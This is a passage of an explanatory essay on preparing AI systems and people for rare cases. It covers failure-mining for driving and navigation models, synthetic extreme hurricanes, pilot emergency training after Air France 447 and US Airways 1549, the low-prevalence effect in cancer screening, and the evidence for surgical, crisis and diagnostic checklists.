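$$\min_\theta\ \max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where $s$ is a type of situation, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing traffic, and $G(s)$ produces many variations of it. This resembles worst-group training, except that nobody has to list the groups in advance. Averaging over the variations matters because the single worst example in a large data set is often a mislabelled one, and training harder on it would teach the model the wrong answer.

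A program called Meteor looks for situations that a driving model handles badly. It examines a failure and suggests a possible cause, for example that the model misses pedestrians whose head or legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of video for phrases like "feet hidden by car hood". If the model does clearly worse than usual on the matching clips, Meteor adds them to the training data. When there are too few real clips, a second tool, Genario, generates artificial ones with varied light, weather and obstacle positions.

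The approach is sensible, but the evidence for it is a company's own description. Neither that article nor Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports how much the tools reduced failures or whether they made ordinary driving worse. Meteor is also designed to exclude what Mobileye calls "black swan" events, combinations of rare conditions that are essentially unrepeatable, and it can target only failures that it can describe in words.

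### Rare cases and hard cases

A study of robot navigation shows how much searching for failures can differ from searching for rare events. In *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 500 hours of video filmed by people walking through 30 cities. The model had to plan the next five steps of the path from the last few frames and a nearby goal.

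They scored each moment for rarity by how unusual its combination of objects, positions and movement was, and called the top 5% rare. They called a moment hard if the model's planned path was among the 3% furthest from the real one, either on average or at the end point. Only 24% of the hard moments were rare, and only 14% of the rare moments were hard.

These two percentages don't quite fit the definitions. The hard cases made up 4.9% of the total, nearly the same share as the rare cases, so the two sets should overlap by nearly the same percentage in both directions. Even so, the figures clearly show that a rare case was about three times as likely to be hard as an average one, but that most hard cases were common situations. A developer who collected more examples of rare cases would have missed about three-quarters of the model's worst failures.

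Xia and colleagues then trained the model further on different selections of cases. The table gives the average distance between the planned and real paths on new videos. The hard cases are those on which the original model did worst.

| Extra training on | All cases | Hard cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9.4 cm | 28.6 cm |
| Random cases | 9.1 cm | 27.7 cm |
| Hard cases | 12.1 cm | 23.0 cm |
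| Hard and random cases | 9.3 cm | 21.7 cm |

Training on hard cases alone made the model 29% worse overall. Mixing in random cases prevented that decline and gave the best result on the hard cases, reducing error by 24%. Most of that gain is probably real, because extra training on random cases alone reduced the error by only 3%. Any retrained model would probably improve somewhat on the hard cases, since they were chosen for the original model's errors. The test doesn't show whether the retrained model has new hard cases.

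### Making extreme storms

Searching the logs can't turn up events more extreme than any on record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) make such events out of ordinary ones. They kept a weather model fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the weather data, rather than adjusting the model to fit the data as is usual.

They started from the state of the atmosphere two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022 and made 1,000 small adjustments to it to reduce a loss. The loss was low when the forecast had very low pressure off the US East Coast, near where Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, and it penalized large changes to the starting weather. After the adjustments, the forecast storm turned west toward the coast, as Sandy had, and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with Sandy's minimum of 940 hPa. The method also turned four other Atlantic hurricanes into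 storms with lower pressure than Sandy.

The model divides the world into cells about 300 km across at the equator, which is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. A version with cells a quarter as wide gave a slightly weaker storm of 929 hPa from the same starting weather.

It is also unclear how likely such storms are. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting weather, none produced anything like the extreme storm. A forecasting model trained on many artificial storms might predict them far too often, just as balanced data inflated estimates of cancer risk. Nobody can correct for that without knowing how common the storms are. Hakim and Agrawal leave training on artificial storms to future work. A good test would be to add these storms to the training data of the FourCastNet copies trained without major hurricanes, and check whether they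 still underestimate real ones.

### Rules and reference works

AI systems can get some knowledge about rare cases without training examples. A program can look it up, which is why adding search tools raised accuracy on rare diseases so much, or a developer can write it down as a rule. A driver can learn from one sentence to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and a rule in a car's software works equally well however rare such buses are.

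The rule depends on the car recognising the bus. If 1 vehicle in 10,000 is such a bus and the car's vision system misidentifies 0.1% of the others as one, the car will stop needlessly for about ten ordinary vehicles for each necessary stop.

Rules help most when a system recognises the situation but responds badly. The Waymo car that entered a flooded road had already detected the water, so a strict rule against driving into it would have stopped the car. Such a rule would also stop cars at some harmless puddles. Closed freeway lanes seem harder, since Waymo's cars kept entering them despite a separate check on their planned paths.

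A rule can also be wrong in an unusual case its author didn't consider. For example, a self-driving car that never crosses a red light will block the road when a police officer waves it through.

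## How are pilots prepared for emergencies they may never meet?

When an autopilot encounters a situation it can't handle, it usually switches off and leaves the flying to the pilots, who may not have seen it before either. If a failure occurs once in a million flying hours, a pilot who flies 15,000 hours in a career has about a 1.5% chance of ever experiencing it. Most pilots therefore won't learn what to do from experience, so airlines rely on simulators and written procedures.

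Automation also leaves pilots with less practice at ordinary flying. The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, covers Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. One of the copilots had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes during each, hand-flying made up less than 1% of his time in the air.

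### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this lack of practice is dangerous. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

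Someone who takes over has to control the machine and work out what has gone wrong, and both abilities fade without use. An operator who is out of practice may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth around its target, and then can't tell whether the fault or the correction caused the swings. Rarely used knowledge is also harder to recall. Yet people usually take over when something is wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.

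Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A pilot who takes over from a failed autopilot has to act without that preparation and may have little time to catch up.

Watching for failures is hard too. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

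Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Her argument also applies to AI systems that pass uncertain cases to a person. A doctor who saw only those cases, which are the hardest, would lose practice on ordinary ones.

Bainbridge warned that skills deteriorate when automation leaves them unused, but she reported no experiment of her own. Casner, Geven and Recker (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. So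 Bainbridge's warning seems to hold better for mental skills than for physical ones.

### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours into the flight, the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Soon afterwards, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings were wrong, and the autopilot switched itself off.

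All the speed displays recovered from this failure within about a minute. The aircraft needed small corrections to keep its wings level, but its control system would have held it at nearly the same height without help. The copilot at the controls nevertheless pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

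| Time since the autopilot switched off | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes control at 35,000 feet and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the first copilot applies full thrust and keeps the nose up |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft has peaked at 38,000 feet and is falling through 35,000 at about 10,000 feet a minute |
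| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and none of the three pilots mentioned it. The system was designed to ignore its measurements of the wing's angle whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning fell silent while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again, and at least twice he responded by raising the nose.

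All three pilots had practised a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator, the copilot at the controls only four months earlier. But the exercise had little in common with the emergency:

| | Simulator exercise | Flight 447 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage of flight | Climb shortly after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet |
| Automatic protection against a stall | Working | Lost |
| Alarms | None | An autopilot warning, stall warnings, many screen messages, and an altitude alert for 34 of the first 46 seconds |
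| What the pilots expected | A known scenario | A routine flight |

Air France couldn't train pilots in the procedure for every stage of flight, so it sensibly chose flight near the ground, where a loss of airspeed readings is most dangerous. But its A330 and A340 pilots had reported nine such failures between May 2008 and March 2009, all in cruise between 31,000 and 38,000 feet. Neither copilot had ever practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude.

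The copilot may have applied the wrong stall procedure. The one for take-off called for full thrust with the nose raised by about 12.5 degrees, and the BEA thinks he may have remembered that figure. The engines have enough spare power for this to work near the ground, but not near the aircraft's maximum altitude.

The investigators also reviewed 17 similar incidents. Those crews survived, although they rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed and many of them thought the stall warning made no sense. Flight 447 differed in its long climb, and the BEA could only suggest reasons for it. The mismatch between the drill and the emergency probably added to the crew's confusion, but one accident is not enough to tell whether a better drill would have saved them.

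Air France knew about the earlier incidents and was already replacing the probes. It had modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. But the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities believed the written procedure kept the risk under control in the meantime, and overlooked how rarely crews used it.

### The same emergency without the cue

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how much pilots' handling of a practised emergency depends on its taking the form they know from training. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes their experiment, which they published in 2013. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them three emergencies that airlines practise regularly: a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear (a sudden change of wind)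 close to the ground. Each pilot faced these emergencies both as they appear in training and in a less predictable form, as they might arise on a real flight.

The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way to the familiar form, but their responses to the unexpected form were less appropriate and varied greatly. They had just shown that they knew the right response, so ignorance can't explain the difference. Casner, Geven and Williams concluded that routine drills give pilots plenty of practice in responding to an emergency but little in recognising one.

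Pilots can take shortcuts in a predictable drill, much as an image classifier can rely on the background. If the engine always fails at the same moment of take-off, a pilot can react to the timing and rely less on the instruments. The response will then look perfect in every test with the same timing.

The experiment tested 18 pilots on one type of aircraft, so it can't give a precise estimate of how much surprise lowers performance on real flights. The unexpected versions may have been harder for other reasons, since the pilots had to handle them during other tasks. But pilots in a simulator suspect that something will go wrong, so surprise could have a larger effect on a quiet night flight.

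### Practising without knowing what comes next

Researchers in the Netherlands had found that surprise made airline pilots worse at recovering from a stall. To test a possible remedy, they trained 20 airline pilots to handle uneven thrust in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs with engine or rudder failures, for about half an hour in total.

Ten of the pilots knew which failure was coming and practised each kind of failure in a block, with many exact repeats. The other ten got the failures in mixed order, with changes in the timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft affected. This second group learned what had gone wrong only after their first attempt at each problem.

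In the main test, one engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nobody had practised landing an aircraft in that condition. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

Pilots with varied practice had been slower to identify failures during practice, so an instructor who compared the groups at that stage might well have chosen the worse method.

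In a separate test, where the airspeed indicator slowly drifted away from the true speed, the two groups did about equally well. Ten pilots per group are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft rather than a general skill in coping with the unexpected. The main test followed soon after the practice, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would last until an emergency years later.

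Bainbridge had pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies. The Dutch results support a narrower version of this advice. Pilots can solve a problem they have never practised when it depends on principles they have learned from several different examples.

### What airlines now have to teach

The Flight Safety Foundation says that loss of control in flight is the largest category of fatal accidents in commercial aviation, and that two American crashes led to changes in training, one in Indiana in 1994 and one near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. In the Buffalo crash, the captain pulled the nose up when the stall warning activated, as the copilot of flight 447 did less than four months later.

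For a long time, stall exercises usually ended at the warning, so pilots practised avoiding a stall but not getting out of one. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in full stalls, which required better simulators. The training also covers unreliable airspeed, hand-flown departures and arrivals, and recovery from upsets, in which an aircraft unintentionally leaves the normal range of angles or speeds. European airlines have had to provide upset training since 2016. Since December 2019, new airline pilots in Europe have also had to take an upset course in a real aircraft.

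Such training covers prevention as well as recovery. *AUPRTA Rev 3.0* (2017), a training aid from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, contains recovery procedures that all the participating aircraft manufacturers agreed on. It also covers flight monitoring and upsets that begin when pilots misuse the automation.

Simulators remain an imperfect substitute for flight. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that pilots can become disoriented when the motion they feel doesn't match what they see. A simulator on the ground also can't reproduce the sustained forces of a violent manoeuvre, and pilots know they aren't in danger. Engineers who train AI models on simulated data face a similar problem when the simulation differs from the real world.

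In evidence-based training, airlines use accident reports, flight recordings and training results to find the situations that cause trouble for each generation of aircraft, then build practice scenarios around them. Instructors assess broad abilities, such as hand-flying, teamwork and decision-making, as well as particular manoeuvres. ICAO published a manual for this approach in 2013. European rules now let airlines choose it in place of traditional recurrent training and checks, and the United States has had its own voluntary programme since 1990.

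Before the crash of flight 447, evidence of this kind could have led Air France to consider a drill at cruising altitude, because all nine reported failures had happened there. But the method depends on finding the relevant incidents. When the airline searched its flight recordings after the crash, it found six more cases that no pilot had reported through the safety system.

### From memory to paper

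Checklists reduce how much pilots have to remember. In aviation, they are traced to the crash of the Boeing Model 299, a prototype bomber, during a demonstration at Wright Field in Ohio on 30 October 1935. The crew had not released a lock that held the control surfaces still while the aircraft was parked. The bomber climbed too steeply, stalled and hit the ground, and two of the men on board died of their injuries. Its pilots were highly experienced, so more training was not an obvious answer. Army pilots instead wrote down the steps for each stage of a flight. The model later went into service as the B-17.

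Forgetting the lock was a mistake in a routine task, the kind that normal checklists are designed to catch. Pilots typically set up the aircraft from memory and then use the list to check that they missed nothing. They do this on every flight, so they stay familiar with the lists and soon complain about a badly written one.

An emergency checklist has to work for people who may never have used it outside a simulator. One pilot reads out each step and carries it out, while the other flies the aircraft. In a NASA study, *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005) explain that written steps help because stress narrows people's attention and reduces how much they can hold in mind, so they are likely to forget steps they could easily recite in a classroom.

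Some emergencies leave no time to read a checklist, so pilots memorize the first steps, called "memory items", and turn to the written list once the aircraft is under control. For unreliable airspeed, pilots first set a safe nose angle and thrust from memory, which gives them time to look up more precise values.

The crew still has to know which checklist to open. On Air France flight 447, both copilots said something was wrong with the speed readings, but neither called for the matching procedure. The screen showed consequences of the failure, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but not the failure itself. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, compares the procedures to a dictionary in which the crew has to find the correct entry.

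### The right checklist at the wrong altitude

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of birds soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The crew knew at once what had failed. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how the captain took the controls and asked the first officer to find the checklist for losing thrust in both engines.

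The checklist used on Flight 1549 had three parts and was written for engine failure at cruising altitude, where a crew has time to try several restarts. The plane had reached only about 3,060 feet. The pilots realised they were flying too slowly for the best chance of a restart and were too low to gain speed by diving. The first officer was still on the first part, and had not reached the steps for landing on water, when the captain had to land on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the birds struck.

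All 155 people on board survived. NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the report by US accident investigators, attributes this partly to the pilots' decisions and teamwork. It also credits the cabin crew, the rescuers nearby and luck, since the aircraft had slides that doubled as rafts even though it wasn't required to carry them on this flight.

One of the captain's most useful actions was starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity, before anyone had opened the checklist. The NTSB found that this kept the flight controls in their normal mode, with automatic protection against a stall. That protection was valuable because he had trouble holding his intended speed on the final approach, and the wing was meeting the air at a steep angle. The crew of flight 447 had lost the same protection when their speed readings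 failed.

The captain could act quickly partly because the first officer was working through the checklist. The checklist failed them because nobody had written it for a low altitude, and the NTSB asked the regulator to require manufacturers to produce one for that case and airlines to adopt it. The case therefore doesn't show that pilots should trust their judgement over a checklist.

Another checklist would help a crew in the same position, but it would also give every crew one more procedure to choose from. The BEA lists too many procedures, or overly detailed ones, among the reasons pilots may be unprepared for unusual situations. A single checklist that began with an altitude check could avoid some of that difficulty, but only for failures where its writers had thought to include that check.

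## Do drills and checklists help doctors with rare cases?

Doctors have borrowed simulators and checklists from aviation. Unlike pilots, some doctors also have to search large numbers of normal cases for an abnormal one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers in North American breast screening at three or four per 1,000 women. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 250 women's scans a week would see no cancer in about two weeks out of five.

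### Why searchers miss rare targets

In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for targets in artificial baggage scans. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the scans contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. This is called the prevalence effect, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

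Wolfe and two colleagues later mixed test mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* gives Wolfe's estimate that rarity may explain about half the cancers that screening misses.

A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose each scan gives the searcher an impression of some strength, which varies with a standard deviation of 1 around 0 when there is no target and around $d'$ when there is one. The searcher reports a target if the impression is stronger than a threshold $t$. If a share $p$ of scans contain a target, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

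$$t = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $d' = 3$, it works out as follows:

| Scans with a target | Best threshold | Targets missed | Empty scans wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 51% | 0.1% |

So a searcher who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would miss half of the rare targets, more than Wolfe's volunteers did. The shift is sensible if the goal is to minimize mistakes, but that is the wrong goal in cancer screening, because missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman for another scan. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1% prevalence would be 1.5 again.

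Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the pattern this model predicts. When targets were rare, searchers' thresholds rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large amount, while their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. Professionals and novices did not differ detectably.

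The real effect may be smaller than these experiments suggest. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they were right, but radiologists seldom get such quick feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, a common sign that journals have favoured striking results.

Haste also causes misses, since people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that searchers avoided many misses when they could correct a hasty answer. The prevalence effect may also be weak when targets are easy to see. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found none in a fairly easy task.

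### Adding targets to the search

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list many failed attempts to correct the prevalence effect. Making people wait before answering didn't remove it, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Asking them to pick whatever looked most like a target removed the effect, but then they picked something in every empty image. When the researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

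Making targets less rare works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. In some sessions, they mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and they raised false alarms in fewer than 2.2% of the displays without a T.

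This resembles oversampling rare cases when training a model, and it has a similar weakness. When students had to look for both T and O, the extra displays mainly helped them find whichever letter appeared more often in those displays. A hospital could slip known cancers into a radiologist's workload, but this might not help the radiologist find a kind of tumour that the extra cases didn't include.

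Many countries already require airports to use a similar system, which adds images of guns and explosives to X-rays of real passengers' bags, then tells the screener that the threat was fake. Its main purpose is to train and monitor staff, but Becker and colleagues think it may also improve detection directly.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method, with short bursts of common targets, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

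### Settling on the first explanation

Even a doctor who notices every symptom can explain them wrongly. Anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first explanation, can lead a doctor to settle on a diagnosis too early. This habit, called premature closure, also appeared in the AI systems' errors. The first explanation affects which questions a doctor asks and which tests they order, so they won't order the test that would reveal a disease they haven't considered. The first diagnosis also goes into the patient's records, where it can anchor the next doctor.

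People with rare diseases typically wait around five years for a diagnosis, and Kyra, whose case OpenAI's model helped to solve, waited almost 19. These delays don't measure doctors' mistakes, because patients spend some of the time waiting for specialists and some diseases show few signs at first. Doctors also check common explanations first, so one who rules out four of them, with three months between appointments, reaches the rare one after a year without making a mistake.

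### Checklists for every operation

Checklists could help with several of these problems, but doctors use the word for very different tools. The best known is the checklist that surgical teams go through at every operation. It guards against slips such as operating on the wrong side of the body, so it addresses rare mistakes in ordinary cases more than rare diseases.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Surgical teams read items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. Deaths and complications both fell sharply after the hospitals introduced the checklist, and many countries soon adopted the checklist.

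Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals after the province told its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. They compared operations in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

In a Norwegian trial, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues used a stronger design. They introduced the checklist in stages and in random order, so that groups still waiting for it could serve as a comparison. The Norwegian figures in the table come from a later presentation by Haugen (2018).

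| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 | 2,212 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 | 3,083 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% | 1.6% → 1.0% (could be chance) |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% | 19.9% → 12.4% |

Ontario's result can't be due to a small sample. If the checklist had cut deaths there by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the death rate would have fallen to about 0.38%. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 20% to a slight increase.

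Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, argued that the Ontario checklist failed because teams didn't really use it. In *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, published in The Hospitalist, he cites a Dutch study in which teams fully completed the list at only 39% of operations. Recent video evidence supports his suspicion about self-reports. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) examined the check before the first cut in 212 procedures at one hospital. Staff reported completing 95.5% of the items on average, but the recordings showed that they completed 46.8%.

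Leape also thought three months was too soon to see an effect. This is less convincing, because Haynes and colleagues started counting in the first week of use, and five of their eight hospitals reached their target number of patients in under three months.

Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, replied that the early studies had probably exaggerated the benefit. Halving deaths seemed implausible because earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half. They also noted that teams skip the checklist most often in emergencies, so a study that counted only completed checklists would leave out many of the sickest patients. This omission can't explain the 2009 result, because Haynes and colleagues enrolled consecutive patients whether or not the team had completed every step. But staff in the eight hospitals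 knew researchers were watching, which may have improved their work.

The hospitals also differed in how routinely they followed safety steps before the checklist. Teams in the eight hospitals carried out all six of the basic safety steps the researchers tracked, such as counting sponges, for only 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. In Ontario, several of the steps had already been standard for years. A review of 25 studies, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, found that complications fell in poorer settings but not in developed countries.

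Norway is a rich country, though, and its trial still found far fewer complications. The checklist therefore probably reduces complications when teams use it properly, but requiring them to use it doesn't ensure that they use it properly. The evidence that it prevents deaths is weaker.

### Checklists for emergencies

A crisis checklist is for an emergency that the team may never have seen. If an emergency happens in 1 in 50,000 operations, a hospital that performs 50,000 operations a year would see about one case a year, but an anaesthetist who attends 600 a year would see one about every 83 years.

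Hoffman's *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events* describes a 2013 trial in which Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through simulated emergencies such as cardiac arrest, massive bleeding and air bubbles in the blood. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its emergencies with checklists and the other half from memory. Across 106 simulations, the teams missed 6% of the key steps with checklists and 23% without. Every team did better with checklists. In a simulation of a dangerously slow heartbeat, a team without a checklist took over ten minutes to get an external pacemaker working because the setting was too low.

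This is strong evidence that checklists help people remember what to do, since each team worked both with and without them, but it is weaker evidence that they help patients. The teams knew that something was about to go wrong, and actors played the surgeons because few real ones volunteered.

A trial on real patients would be almost impossible for the rarest emergencies. If a checklist halved the death rate in an emergency from 10% to 5%, detecting this reliably would take about 870 cases. For an emergency that occurs once in 50,000 operations, the trial would need to cover about 43 million operations.

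Most other simulations have had results similar to those of Arriaga and colleagues. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites a simulation on a surgical ward in which a written aid reduced missed steps from 33% to 10%. But *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports a randomised trial with primary care teams in which checklists made almost no difference, except that teams treated dangerously low blood sugar faster.

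The primary care teams' difficulties were often practical. They had trouble finding the concentrated glucose in 18% of the low-blood-sugar cases, and they misused the adrenaline injector in 76% of the cases where they tried to use it. A checklist that includes adrenaline won't help a nurse much if she has never handled the injector.

### What drills add

The same trial suggests that even one drill can help. The teams typically took 186 seconds to give oxygen in the first simulated emergency and 96 seconds in the second. The emergencies were different, so practice may not explain the whole improvement. Because the teams drilled at their own workplaces, managers also learned where equipment was hard to find or use. Fixing those problems would help in a real emergency even if the staff forgot what they had practised.

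Skills learned on resuscitation courses typically fade within six months to a year, and practical skills fade faster than knowledge. Someone who takes such a course every two years could spend more than half the time out of practice. Shorter, more frequent drills seem better suited to maintaining skills, particularly for actions that a checklist can't teach.

Drills and checklists also support each other. *Simulation Competition Enhances Emergency Manual Uses During Actual Critical Events* describes a four-step method for introducing emergency manuals, in which staff train with a manual before using it. A team that has never opened the manual would have to learn its layout during the crisis. The team also has to recognise the emergency before it can find the right page, as on Air France flight 447. Arriaga's cards included a section headed "Have we considered?", which may help when the first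 guess is wrong.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

Diagnostic checklists are meant to prevent premature closure, which is settling on a diagnosis too early. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) proposes general reminders about how to think, lists of diseases that could explain a symptom, and lists of common pitfalls. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* describes one reminder for doctors to consider what else the illness could be and whether they have enough evidence for their first diagnosis.

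*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared a reminder with a list of diseases. In the study, 90 medical students in Berlin were given six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. Others did the same but also received a list of 17 diagnoses, which included the right one for only half of the patients.

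| | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence | Time per patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Reminder to consider alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without it | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

(The students rated their confidence from 10 to 100.)

The reminder made no clear difference to accuracy. The list helped a lot when it contained the answer. When it didn't, the students were more confident than those without help but no more accurate, and possibly slightly less accurate. In the blood-disease study, AI suggestions that left out the correct disease also helped little.

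A list of 17 diagnoses can cover most of the common causes of breathlessness, but it can't include hundreds of rare ones, so patients with rare diseases are the most likely to find their diagnosis missing from the list. The experiment doesn't show how well lists work for experienced doctors with rare cases, because its participants were students and all six patients had fairly common conditions.

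Tests in clinics have been less encouraging. Ely and Graber (2015), in *Checklists to prevent diagnostic errors*, randomly assigned 14 doctors either to read a list of diagnoses aloud after examining a patient or to work as usual. The list did not significantly reduce errors, but the trial had only 100 patients and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. *Diagnostic Errors* also found no significant difference among trainee surgeons. Some narrower checklists have done better, and *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, cites two studies in which checklists improved diagnosis in cardiology.

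AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the evidence for diagnostic checklists "thin". It points out that successful checklists in other areas name specific tasks, such as washing your hands with soap, and prevent lapses of attention or memory. A checklist item like "consider other diagnoses" is much vaguer, and a doctor who has never heard of a disease can't consider it.

Longer lists could also lead to too many tests. Suppose a doctor tests a patient for 16 diseases the patient doesn't have, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the errors are independent, the patient has a 56% chance of at least one false alarm, and each false alarm may lead to more tests, worry or harmful treatment.

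Kämmer and colleagues found no increase in testing, but their students could order simulated tests for free and already used 24 of the 30 available without any help. An emergency-department study by Graber and colleagues is more informative because doctors used the checklists with real patients. The checklists helped them think of additional diagnoses without large changes in the number of tests they ordered. A doctor can often check an unlikely diagnosis by asking another question or looking again at an earlier result, and order a test only if this makes the disease seem more likely.
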